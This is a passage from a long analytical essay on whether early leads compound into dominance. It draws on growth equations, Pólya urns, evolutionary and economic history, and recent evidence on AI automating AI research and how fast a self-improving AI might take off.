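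With p = 1, diffusion can stop a lead from growing without eliminating it. If the leader's growth advantage is 10 percentage points a year and diffusion closes 20 per cent of L each year, the lead settles at L = 0.5, a ratio of 1.65. Copying alone can't put the follower in front, because there is less to copy as the gap closes, so the follower has to be better at something to overtake.

A leader can also try to reduce δ by keeping secrets or guarding its model weights. How large δ is for AI and whether p is above 1 for AI research are empirical questions.

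### Luck

In the equations above, the same start always leads to the same finish. A real competition also has lucky discoveries and failed projects, and the standard model of these is an urn that Florian Eggenberger and George Pólya described in 1923. The urn might start with one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it along with a new ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

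The first draw moves the drawn colour's share from a half to two-thirds, while the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The share therefore settles at a level that depends mostly on the early draws. With this starting point, every final share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely.

In a generalized Pólya urn, a colour's chance of gaining the next ball is proportional to the number of balls it has, raised to the power p. Pólya's original urn is the case p = 1. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) gives a full account of what happens as p varies. With p below 1, the shares of equally attractive colours become equal whatever the start. With p = 1, if one colour is even slightly more attractive, its share tends to 100 per cent. With p above 1, one colour eventually receives every new ball, but chance can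 decide which.

When p is above 1, a starting lead improves the odds of winning. Gottfried and Grosskinsky review a formula for large urns in which the effect of a lead depends on its size relative to the square root of the number of balls. For p = 2, a start of 105 balls against 95 gives the leader about an 89 per cent chance of winning. With 10,500 against 9,500, the same proportions, the leader is almost certain to win, because the luck in so many small steps averages out. If a handful of breakthroughs accounts for most progress in AI, a 10 per cent lead helps less than it would in a field that advances by thousands of small improvements.

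A close race is also weak evidence that no one will eventually win, because a winner can take a long time to emerge. Oliveira (2018), in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, studied two bins that gain balls in the same way with p above 1. If a bin starts with 52 per cent of a very large number of balls, its share will almost certainly never fall to 51 per cent. But if the bins start with few balls, the chance that they are still fairly close after n balls falls only in proportion to n^(1−p). With p = 1.1, multiplying the number of balls by ten reduces that chance by only a fifth.

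The economist W. Brian Arthur applied similar reasoning to markets in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). In his model, buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology improves as more people adopt it, so a buyer will choose the other technology if it is far enough ahead.

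Suppose buyers switch to the other technology once it is more than 20 users ahead. Until then, A's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one with each buyer. Once either technology is 21 users ahead, every later buyer chooses it. From a level start, this takes 441 buyers on average, and each technology has an even chance of getting there first. A small initial lead of five users raises A's chance to only 62 per cent.

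The result changes if adoption makes a technology less attractive, for example by using up a scarce input. Buyers then switch to whichever technology is behind, and the market splits about evenly. Arthur also found that both technologies can survive if their improvements level off.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) became the standard reference on the subject. Four leading journals had rejected it over six years, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, at a time when increasing returns seemed rare in economics. The paper concludes that an economy can get locked into a technology that isn't the best available, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not undo the choice. However, its model leaves out strategy. Nobody owns the technologies or can cut prices to win customers, whereas a developer that saw a rival getting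 15 users ahead would presumably respond.

The table shows who wins under each set of assumptions. It leaves out luck, diffusion and limits to growth unless a row includes them.

| Assumptions | Who wins | Does the size of the first lead matter? |
|---|---|---|
| p below 1, equal efficiency | Nobody; the sizes converge | No |
| p below 1, unequal efficiency | The more efficient competitor gets the larger share, but both survive | No |
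| p = 1, equal growth rates | The early leader stays ahead by the same ratio | Yes, it fixes the final ratio |
| p = 1, unequal growth rates | The faster grower | Only for how long overtaking takes |
| p above 1, equal efficiency | The early leader | Any lead is enough, but a bigger one tells sooner |
| p above 1, unequal efficiency | Whoever has the larger k·x^(p−1) at the start | Yes, it can outweigh lower efficiency |
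| p above 1, separate limits to growth | The early leader for a while, then the follower catches up | Only if the leader acts before then |
| p above 1, with diffusion | The early leader if feedback outpaces diffusion; otherwise nobody | Yes, a large lead may grow where a small one would shrink |
| Pólya's urn (p = 1, with luck) | Usually nobody outright; early draws largely fix the shares | Yes, it raises the leader's expected share |
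| Urn with p above 1, or Arthur's model with increasing returns | One competitor takes nearly everything, and luck can decide which | Yes, it improves the odds |

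## Have early leaders kept their advantage in evolution and in human history?

All known cells use nearly the same genetic code, build proteins with the same machinery and carry energy in the same molecule. They almost certainly inherited these features from a common ancestor. Biologists call it LUCA, the last universal common ancestor, and place it at the split between Bacteria and Archaea, the two oldest surviving branches of life.

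All surviving cells descend from the last universal common ancestor (LUCA), so the concentration claim holds for life on Earth. It is harder to judge whether LUCA's line won because it was ahead near the start, as the early-leader claim requires.

### The common ancestor had neighbours

Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, estimated what this ancestor (LUCA) was like and when it lived. They dated it to about 4.2 billion years ago, roughly 300 million years after the collision that formed the Moon. Their method used genes that had already duplicated before LUCA. Every later branch inherited both copies, so each split in the tree of life appears twice in the data, and the researchers could use some of their fossil dates twice.

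They then compared the histories of thousands of gene families with a tree of 700 microbes, allowing for genes that had jumped from one species to another. LUCA probably had about 2,600 proteins, as many as some bacteria have today. Most of the basic parts of a cell already existed, so a great deal of evolution separated LUCA from the first replicator.

LUCA probably didn't live alone either. If it fed on organic compounds, other organisms must have made them, since non-living sources were scarce. If it lived on hydrogen and carbon dioxide instead, its waste, which seems to have been acetate, would have fed other microbes. It also had 19 families of proteins that modern microbes use to defend themselves against viruses, which suggests that viruses were already attacking cells.

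This evidence is indirect because family trees of living species trace only those species' ancestors. Nobody can count the other organisms that lived alongside LUCA or say how they compared with it. Some may have been related to LUCA through the same origin of life. Their lines appear to have died out, although Moody and colleagues think a few of their genes may survive in modern microbes.

*The Cosmic Zoo* gives three possible reasons why all life has the same biochemistry. The earliest form of life may have eaten the organic matter that any later form would have needed to get started. Life may have begun several times and arrived at the same chemistry because it works best. Or the origin of life may be so unlikely that it happened only once, in which case there were no separate origins to compete. Only the first explanation involves a leader that won by starting early and blocking everyone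 else.

*Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* points out that any rival forms of life must also have disappeared very early, before most of the traits that later let life reshape the planet had evolved. Those traits can't be the reason our form of life won.

### How a line can win without being better

In 1983 the palaeontologists David Raup and James Valentine calculated what would happen if life had begun several times and luck alone decided which forms lasted. In their models, species split in two or die out at random. If both are equally likely, a form of life that starts as a single species has a 1/(1+T) chance of surviving for T average species lifetimes. For example, it has a 1 in 20 chance of surviving for 19 lifetimes.

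With ten separate origins, the chance that anything survives that long is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. If anything does, the chance that it comes from just one origin is 79 per cent. Raup and Valentine concluded that life probably wouldn't have lasted without multiple origins, and that even ten would most likely have left a single surviving form. As *Some Problems in Proving the Existence of the Universal Common Ancestor* summarises the point, the survivor need not have been unique or superior.

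*Survival and selection biases in early animal evolution* compares such random survival to a gambler's ruin. A gambler with one chip can go broke after a single bad hand, even at fair odds, while one with a thousand chips can play for a long time. Similarly, a lineage with ten species is less likely to die out than a lineage with one. The lineages that last therefore tend to be those that happened to branch quickly at the start, and in hindsight their luck looks like an early advantage.

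Members of a single species can also come to share one ancestor without that ancestor having had any advantage. If a population always has N members, each with a parent picked at random from the previous generation, any two members have a 1/N chance of sharing a parent. Their lines of descent therefore meet N generations back, on average. Tracing every member's line back takes only about twice as long, 2N generations, to reach a single founder, because the first mergers happen quickly when there are many pairs of lines that could meet. In a population of 1,000, that is about 2,000 generations, and each founder has the same 1-in-1,000 chance of being the ancestor of everyone.

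Everyone alive today descends from one woman through an unbroken line of mothers. She probably lived between 100,000 and 200,000 years ago, when thousands of other women were also alive, and she needn't have been special.

An advantage helps, but not reliably. A founder with 1 per cent more surviving offspring than the rest has about a 2 per cent chance of becoming everyone's ancestor. In a population of a million, that is 20,000 times an ordinary member's chance. Most such lines still die out, usually because their few early descendants die by accident.

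Luck among individual cells can't be the whole explanation for LUCA, though. Even at one generation a day, there have been only about 1.5 trillion generations since it lived. Random loss could have reduced the population to one line in that time only if there were fewer than about 800 billion cells, less than a gram of bacteria. Something else must have sped up the loss of lines, such as real advantages, mass die-offs or small groups founding new populations. Raup and Valentine's calculation avoids this problem because it counts species, which are far fewer than cells.

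### Bacteria that came from behind

Biologists can rerun the evolution of bacteria, though not the origin of life. In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestral strain. Every day his laboratory moves 1 per cent of each population into a fresh flask, where it grows back 100-fold. Lenski explains in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli* that this is about 6.6 generations a day, and that the populations have passed 75,000 generations. The laboratory keeps frozen samples, which it can revive to compete against each other.

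Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011), in *Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population*, revived bacteria from generation 500 of one population. They knew which mutations would take over by generation 1,500, so they could pick two strains of "eventual winners" and two of "eventual losers". All four were 13 to 23 per cent fitter than the ancestor, but the eventual winners were 6.3 per cent less fit than the eventual losers. If that gap had stayed the same, the winners would have been extinct within about another 350 generations.

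To test whether the winners had simply been lucky, the researchers started ten new populations from each strain and let all 40 evolve for 883 generations, about as long as the two groups had coexisted the first time. The first improvement to spread was larger in the winners' populations, but it still left them about 4.5 per cent behind. By the end, the winners' populations were 2.1 per cent ahead on average, though not every one could beat every descendant of the losers.

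One of the losers' early mutations made them grow faster, but it also made later changes to a gene called *spoT* nearly useless. In the original strain, a change to *spoT* gave an advantage of about 9 per cent. Such changes appeared in six of the winners' 20 replayed populations and in none of the losers' 20. Other interactions between mutations must have helped too, because most of the winners' populations caught up without a *spoT* change.

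The losers led in growth rate, which decides the winner when growth is exponential and the rates stay fixed. Here the rates could evolve, and over a thousand generations the outcome depended on how much room each line had left to improve. Lines compete in a similar way in influenza, yeast and HIV. According to *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* (Li and Barton, 2024), even a very helpful mutation can die out if it appears in a line that is otherwise doing badly.

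The experiment also produced populations in which no single group took over. Lenski had tried to prevent this by giving the bacteria only a small amount of a single sugar, so that their waste products wouldn't build up and feed a second type. Benjamin Good and colleagues (2017) sequenced all 12 populations every 500 generations, up to generation 60,000, and found that in most of them two rival groups had coexisted for long periods while both kept evolving. In one population, two groups have coexisted for more than 40,000 generations.

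*Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* explains how a slower-growing type of bacteria can survive. The bacteria that grow fastest on sugar release acetate, but they are slow to switch to eating it when the sugar runs out. A slower-growing type that switches quickly can live on that acetate. The more common the fast growers are, the more acetate there is, so the slow type does best when it is rare. When researchers isolated one type from such a pair, it evolved into two types again.

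Even a major breakthrough didn't immediately eliminate the competition. One population evolved the ability to eat citrate, a chemical that had been in every flask from the start, and none of the other 11 populations has done so. Bacteria without the ability survived alongside the citrate-eaters for more than 10,000 generations before dying out. To find out why they died out, the laboratory restarted 20 populations from each of two earlier dates, and the extinction didn't recur in any of them. Lenski suspects the original extinction was caused by an accident, such as impure water or soap left in a flask.

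### Persistence and reversal among nations

Rival countries can copy each other much more easily than rival strains of bacteria can. Even so, some national advantages have lasted a very long time.

In *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?* (2010), the economists Diego Comin, William Easterly and Erick Gong recorded which farming, transport, communications, industrial and military technologies people used in the territories of today's countries in 1000 BC, around AD 1 and in AD 1500. Places that were ahead at one date tended to be ahead at the next, and technology in 1500 was a strong predictor of income today. The economists think this is because each technology makes the next one cheaper to adopt. The early-leader claim depends on this kind of feedback.

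Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson had found the opposite pattern in *Reversal of Fortune* (2002). They looked only at countries that Europeans had colonised, and used the share of people living in towns in 1500 as a measure of early prosperity. The countries that were richer in 1500 were poorer by the late twentieth century. A country whose urban share in 1500 was 10 percentage points lower had about twice the income per person in the late twentieth century. In 1500, India, Mexico and Peru were far more urban than the lands that became the United States, Canada and Australia.

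They argue that Europeans who conquered rich, crowded places set up institutions to extract wealth from the people already there. In emptier places, Europeans settled in large numbers and wanted secure property rights for themselves. Most of the reversal came in the nineteenth century, when the settler countries industrialised and the others largely didn't.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the people living in a place today may not descend from those who lived there in 1500. Most people in Australia, for example, don't. Comin, Easterly and Gong found that early technology predicted income better when they counted the technology of each population's ancestors, wherever those ancestors had lived. Areendam Chanda, Justin Cook and Louis Putterman (2014) then made the same adjustment to the data from *Reversal of Fortune*. The reversal held for territories, but the descendants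 of people from prosperous places were still better off on average. The lineages that led early had mostly kept their advantage by moving to other territories.

Both kinds of study need caution because neighbouring countries tend to resemble each other in climate, religion and much else, so a hundred countries provide far fewer than a hundred independent tests. Morgan Kelly (2019) showed that many published findings of long persistence look much weaker after accounting for this similarity.

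Early advantages can also persist on average without the first leader staying ahead. Egypt and Mesopotamia were among the first places to have writing and cities, but neither Egypt nor Iraq is rich today. Being in the leading group has been a lasting advantage, but the leader within that group has changed many times.

### Britain's lead

Britain began to industrialise decades before any other country. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that its share of the world's manufacturing rose from about 2 per cent in 1750 to 23 per cent in 1880. By 1913 its share had fallen to 14 per cent, while the United States had reached 32 per cent and Germany had moved slightly ahead of Britain. British output was still growing every decade, but other countries' output was growing faster.

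Britain had tried to keep its methods at home. Skilled workers could not legally emigrate until 1824, and a ban on exporting many kinds of machinery lasted until 1843. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States with the designs memorized. By the end of 1790 he had water-powered spinning machines running in Rhode Island.

Followers often did more with British inventions than the British did. In London in 1856, William Perkin discovered the first widely sold synthetic dye, but by 1913 German companies made most of the world's dyes. In 1878 two British cousins found a way to make good steel from iron ore that contained phosphorus. Germany had access to enormous deposits of such ore, so it gained more from the discovery than Britain did.

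Slow growth kept Britain's lead modest too. Output per person grew by about 1 per cent a year for much of the nineteenth century, so it took about 70 years to double. At that rate, a 50-year head start gives a lead ratio of 2^(50/70), or about 1.6. A country with several times as many people could be well behind in output per person and still produce more in total.

### First to market

Businesses offer many more examples than countries do. Early studies of new products found that market pioneers, the first companies to sell a type of product, usually had a large share of the market, about 30 per cent on average. But those studies relied mostly on surveys of companies that still existed. The surveys left out pioneers that had gone bankrupt, and a successful latecomer might wrongly report that it had been first.

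Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis avoided this problem in *Pioneer Advantage* (1993) by using reports written at the time. They traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories. Forty-seven per cent of the pioneers had failed. Their average market share was about 10 per cent, and they still led in only about one category in nine. For example, Chux disposable nappies were on sale well before Pampers arrived in 1961, but Pampers came to dominate the market.

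Companies that led a market during its early growth did far better than its pioneers. Only 8 per cent of these leaders failed, and about half still led when Golder and Tellis did the study, though they had entered 13 years after the pioneers on average. The early-leader claim may therefore be more accurate if "early" means the start of rapid growth, but by then there may already be several strong competitors.

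None of these companies was using its product to invent the next one. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson discusses a closer comparison with self-improving AI, the work of Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

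Hanson thought that even seeing modern software would have helped Engelbart little, because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought the important difference was how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself further. In his view, human brains took over the world for this reason, while Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. This reply is reasonable, but it also makes Engelbart's failure weak evidence about a stronger loop. An AI that did the work of the whole community of builders would also meet Hanson's requirement for many small insights.

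### Did each great transition spread its gains more widely?

Hanson believed that later transitions were less unequal because information leaked more, and in the debate he took this as a good sign for the next transition. On his account, humans displaced their rivals more completely than farmers did, and farmers did so more completely than industrial nations did.

Ancient DNA can test part of this, because it provides good evidence about the spread of modern humans out of Africa. People whose ancestors came from outside Africa have only about 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA, so the newcomers replaced the Neanderthals almost completely. That spread happened much later than the human transition, which Hanson dates to about two million years ago, too long ago to study with DNA from human fossils.

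The record for farming is mixed. Iosif Lazaridis and colleagues (2016) found that the first farmers of the southern Levant and those of western Iran were very different genetically, and that each group descended from local foragers. Neither group had replaced the other, so either farming spread between them as an idea or each group developed it independently.

In Europe, farmers largely replaced foragers. Descendants of farmers from what is now Turkey spread across the continent at roughly a kilometre a year, so nearby foragers had generations to learn from them. Farming may have been easy to observe, but most of the foragers' lines still died out. Some groups did mix, and Mark Lipson and colleagues (2017) found that farmers in Hungary, Germany and Spain acquired more forager ancestry over time. Selina Brace and colleagues (2019) found that farmers in Britain, where farming arrived around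 4000 BC, had very little ancestry from the foragers who lived there before them.

However, Britain's first farmers did not keep their advantage. Iñigo Olalde and colleagues (2018) found that from about 2400 BC, new arrivals from the continent replaced around 90 per cent of Britain's gene pool within a few centuries. Much of the newcomers' ancestry came from herders on the grasslands north of the Black Sea, whose ancestors hadn't been among the first farmers.

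Farming also began independently in several parts of the world, including China, Mexico, the Andes and New Guinea, so many peoples would have gained from it even if none had learned from another. The wider spread is therefore only partly evidence of leaks, because it also reflects how many groups discovered farming before any one of them could reach the others.

Industry fits Hanson's pattern if the measure is whose descendants survive. The British were about 1 per cent of the world's people in 1750, and their descendants didn't replace the Germans or the Japanese, who built factories of their own. In North America and Australia, though, European settlers did displace most of the original population.

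Industry looks far less equal when measured by income. Lant Pritchett (1997) estimated that the ratio between incomes in the richest and poorest countries grew about fivefold from 1870 to 1990. By Bairoch's figures, China's share of world manufacturing fell from a third in 1750 to less than 4 per cent in 1913. It has since recovered to more than a quarter, so industrial knowledge did eventually reach China, but this took most of two centuries.

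Hanson's trend therefore depends on what one counts, but the evidence supports a narrower version. People usually kept a share of the future if they could learn the new way of life before someone displaced them, and often lost it if they couldn't.

### When growth is faster than copying

The followers in this history were protected because they had time to catch up. Germany was decades behind Britain, but British output per person less than doubled in those decades.

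If a process doubled every year, a follower would need to be no more than eight or nine months behind to stay as close to the leader as industrialising countries were to Britain. If it doubled every month, the limit would be about three weeks. We can't learn from history whether copying would speed up that much, because no past follower had to copy that fast.

Some of the obstacles that slowed copying in the past would still apply. Countries that wanted British industry needed coal, railways and trained workers as well as designs, and followers in AI need chips and power stations. Other delays could disappear. Slater had spent years as an apprentice and then had to rebuild the machines from memory, but someone who stole a finished AI model could use it as soon as they had the computers to run it.

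The historical leaders were also poor at protecting their position. British governments tried to stop machines and workers from leaving, but they couldn't detect what passengers had memorized. The bacteria that eventually lost in Lenski's flask couldn't plan, so the mutation that helped most at the time spread among them, and they lost the chance of a better one. A leader that could plan might have kept several lines of improvement open, or copied the rival's mutation when it appeared.

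Planning can't remove the uncertainty, because the leader may not know which approach has the most room to improve. When Woods and colleagues compared the strains at generation 500, the eventual losers did better on every test of current fitness. They found out which strains had more potential only by letting them evolve for another 883 generations. AI developers face a similar problem when they compare today's models, because benchmarks measure what a system can already do, and the length of a lead also depends on how much further each approach can improve.

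## Could AI that improves AI put one system out of reach?

Britain's followers had decades to catch up, but AI that improves AI could leave a follower far less time. AI systems do part of the research behind the next model. That research yields better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same chips. The developer can then run better AI systems as researchers, and more of them at once, so the next improvements come sooner. If a developer's pace depends on the quality of its own systems, a leader will improve faster than a follower simply because it is ahead.

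I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that it might not, because each improvement can make the next one harder to find. For an explosion to happen, the machines would have to get better at research faster than the research gets harder.

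### The condition for acceleration

One number, usually written r, measures this. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Software efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the cost of training a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

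Suppose that AI does all the research and that the supply of chips is fixed. Doubling software efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers the developer can run. If r = 1, doubling the total research doubles the workforce. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes the same time as the last one. If r = 2, the workforce quadruples and the next doubling takes half as long. If r = ½, the workforce grows only 1.4-fold and the next doubling takes 41 per cent longer. Progress therefore accelerates on fixed hardware when

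r > 1

Software efficiency, A, is proportional to Q^r, where Q is cumulative research effort, and Q grows at a rate proportional to A. Together these give dA/dt = k·A^(2 − 1/r). This is the earlier growth equation with p = 2 − 1/r, so growth is exponential when r = 1 and leads widen when r is greater than 1.

How much a lead widens depends heavily on r. Suppose the leader's software is 1.7 times as efficient as the follower's, which is about six months of progress if efficiency triples every year. By the time the leader's software has improved a million-fold, the ratio is still 1.7 if r = 1, but about 56 if r = 1.2 and about 100,000 if r = 2. These figures assume that the follower copies nothing and that neither developer runs out of improvements.

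### How large is r, and how big is the jump?

Nobody can observe r directly, because no AI yet does all the research. Researchers estimate it from history by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to have roughly tripled each year, which puts r at about 1, the threshold. But one estimate they cite, which includes everything done to a model after its initial training, has efficiency growing tenfold a year. If effort only tripled, r would be about 2.1.

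Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. For image recognition, which has some of the best data, the estimates they used centre on an r of about 1.4, with wide margins of error. Past researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments, so r might be lower on fixed hardware. But the image-recognition data only track how much less compute a system needs to match an old level of performance. Counting new abilities as well would raise r.

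In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) simulated the loop many times with different assumptions. They let r start anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They assumed that full automation would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, and that efficiency could rise by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) before reaching its limits. As software approaches those limits, r falls and the explosion gradually ends.

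Davidson and Houlden put the chance at about 60 per cent that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and at about 20 per cent that it would compress more than ten years into the same time. They assume that AI has already automated AI research, and their figures rest partly on judgement. They say that their paper and the earlier one draw heavily on the same statistical estimates, so the agreement between the two papers isn't independent confirmation.

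Until AI does all the research, whether progress accelerates depends on both r and how much a better model adds to research that people still partly do. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much it would have to add for the acceleration to sustain itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. With r at about 1, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

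They compared this with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them about four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero, so each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent. That is below the threshold, and the true figure is probably lower because engineers probably overestimated the benefit. But the gain per point seems to be rising, and the survey dates from April 2026, so the loop could cross the threshold without any change in r.

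An acceleration could also be brief. If AI is good at improving only one part of the training process, the other parts eventually limit overall progress. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, for example, can become at most twice as efficient.

### Flat, explosive or in between

In December 2008, Yudkowsky argued that a self-improving AI would either stall or improve explosively. He wrote that only an exactly right law of diminishing returns would let a process that feeds its output back into itself "fly through the soft takeoff keyhole" and improve gradually. He compared it to the first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron produced slightly more than one replacement on average. Similarly, self-improvement dies out if each improvement triggers an average of 0.9994 more, but grows without outside help if the average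 is 1.0006.

The equation partly supports him. If r is constant, only r = 1 gives steady exponential growth. But if r is slightly above 1, growth speeds up gradually. With r = 1.2, each doubling of total research takes 13 per cent less time than the one before. If the first takes a year, the next five together take more than three years, which would give other people plenty of time to notice.

Hanson objected, as he did about Engelbart, that progress depends on many small insights from many people. A single team's AI would have to out-innovate everyone else combined, while they kept learning from one another.

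Christiano took a middle position in an influential 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. He expected very fast progress, but without a sudden jump from weak systems to overwhelming ones. His main reason was that someone will build an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement before anyone builds one that is great at it. The mediocre version will already have sped up research and attracted investment, so the great one will have many nearly equal competitors. His proposed test was whether world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

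The rapid rise of human brains, which Yudkowsky had cited against Hanson, looks like a counterexample. Christiano replied that evolution hadn't been selecting apes for their ability to build technology, so a large improvement remained to be found. AI developers are deliberately looking for useful abilities and will usually find the weaker versions first.

So far, the automation of research looks most like the path Christiano described. Developers used AI for routine coding before they used it for research decisions. In a comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude models from 2025 made better research decisions than Anthropic's human researchers half the time, and a model tested in April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time. But world output hasn't come close to doubling in four years, so Christiano's own test is still unresolved.

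Hanson was right that several teams would stay competitive, but he underestimated how much a simple, general method could achieve. In 2008 he praised Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes most of today's techniques as ways of harnessing one much simpler process, which is training a system to predict a very large body of data. This view is closer to Yudkowsky's belief that a few general ideas matter more than a mass of stored knowledge.

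Some innovations have also been large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and the later o3 predict text about equally well but have capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Other developers adopted the method.

None of this tests Yudkowsky's central claim, which was about AI that can redesign itself without human help.

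### Do AI researchers need more chips?

The most serious objection to an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware is that AI researchers would need chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of its models, and the rest into experiments. A laboratory with a million brilliant AI researchers but no more chips might not run more experiments, because the researchers would have to wait for computing time.

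Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five of thinking and programming and five of waiting for experiments. AI that did the thinking and programming instantly would only double the pace. AI that does research also runs on chips, so a developer has to take computing power away from experiments to run more of it.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically also made experiments and training runs more efficient. If the same experiment needs half the computing power next year, a laboratory can run twice as many on the same chips. Better researchers might also waste fewer experiments. In the ten-week example, the waiting time would shrink too.

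This reply works best if small experiments show what will work in large models. If tests are reliable only at nearly full size, and the largest models keep growing, efficiency gains go into bigger experiments instead of more of them. The one statistical study that tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental computing power was inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

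Some algorithms also help only at large scale. In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, a better algorithm adds nothing until the developer has enough computing power to use it, so capabilities on fixed hardware would eventually stop improving, however clever the AI researchers became. But Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that this reliance on scale could support an argument either for or against a software explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

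If chips are the bottleneck, a lead in software would be worth less, and a follower with more chips could overtake the leader. But a leader that already had most of the chips would be even harder to catch.

### Is progress already accelerating?

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published unusually direct evidence of its own progress by reporting how well 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, predicted the same sample of the company's own code. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next in a text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Researchers usually track its logarithm, called pretraining loss.

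*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the nonprofit evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

This doesn't mean that AI became seven times faster at improving itself. The early rate was low partly because OpenAI's pretraining hardly advanced between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI's models still improved a great deal over that period, mostly through reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss leaves out those gains, as Anthropic's chief science officer stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), where he published his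 own company's curve.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers an ordinary explanation for the sudden drop. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. It would also have had spare computing power to use once it found a method that worked. If so, the fast rate should fade once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of the curve may instead be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and the company acknowledges that its test sample was small.

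Evidence from Anthropic bears more directly on the feedback loop. METR had access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

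METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. It compounds only if r meets the condition described earlier. If a tool doubles the pace of research once, research continues at the new pace, but a runaway loop requires the pace to keep rising.

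The doubling at Anthropic could also have another cause. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Nobody credited that to AI doing research, because AI agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's progress doubled about a year later, which may be because it adopted the same technique later. If AI assistance had then added a second doubling, the frontier should have been moving about four times as fast as it did originally, and it wasn't. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also links the earlier change to reasoning models. It found an acceleration in three of four measures, but not in the fourth, a test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

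Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still steered or contributed to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company credited one new model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. But at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

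The two statements are compatible. If improvements are getting harder to find, AI could be doing a large share of the work while only just keeping progress at its old rate. Kavukcuoglu may also have been talking about models that came after the October figures.

AI is probably speeding up research in at least one leading laboratory, perhaps by a factor of less than two. The evidence doesn't establish that this speed-up is self-reinforcing. It also gives little indication of whether the leader is gaining on its rivals, since they can use AI for their own research, including models that the leader sells.

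### How much could six months be worth?

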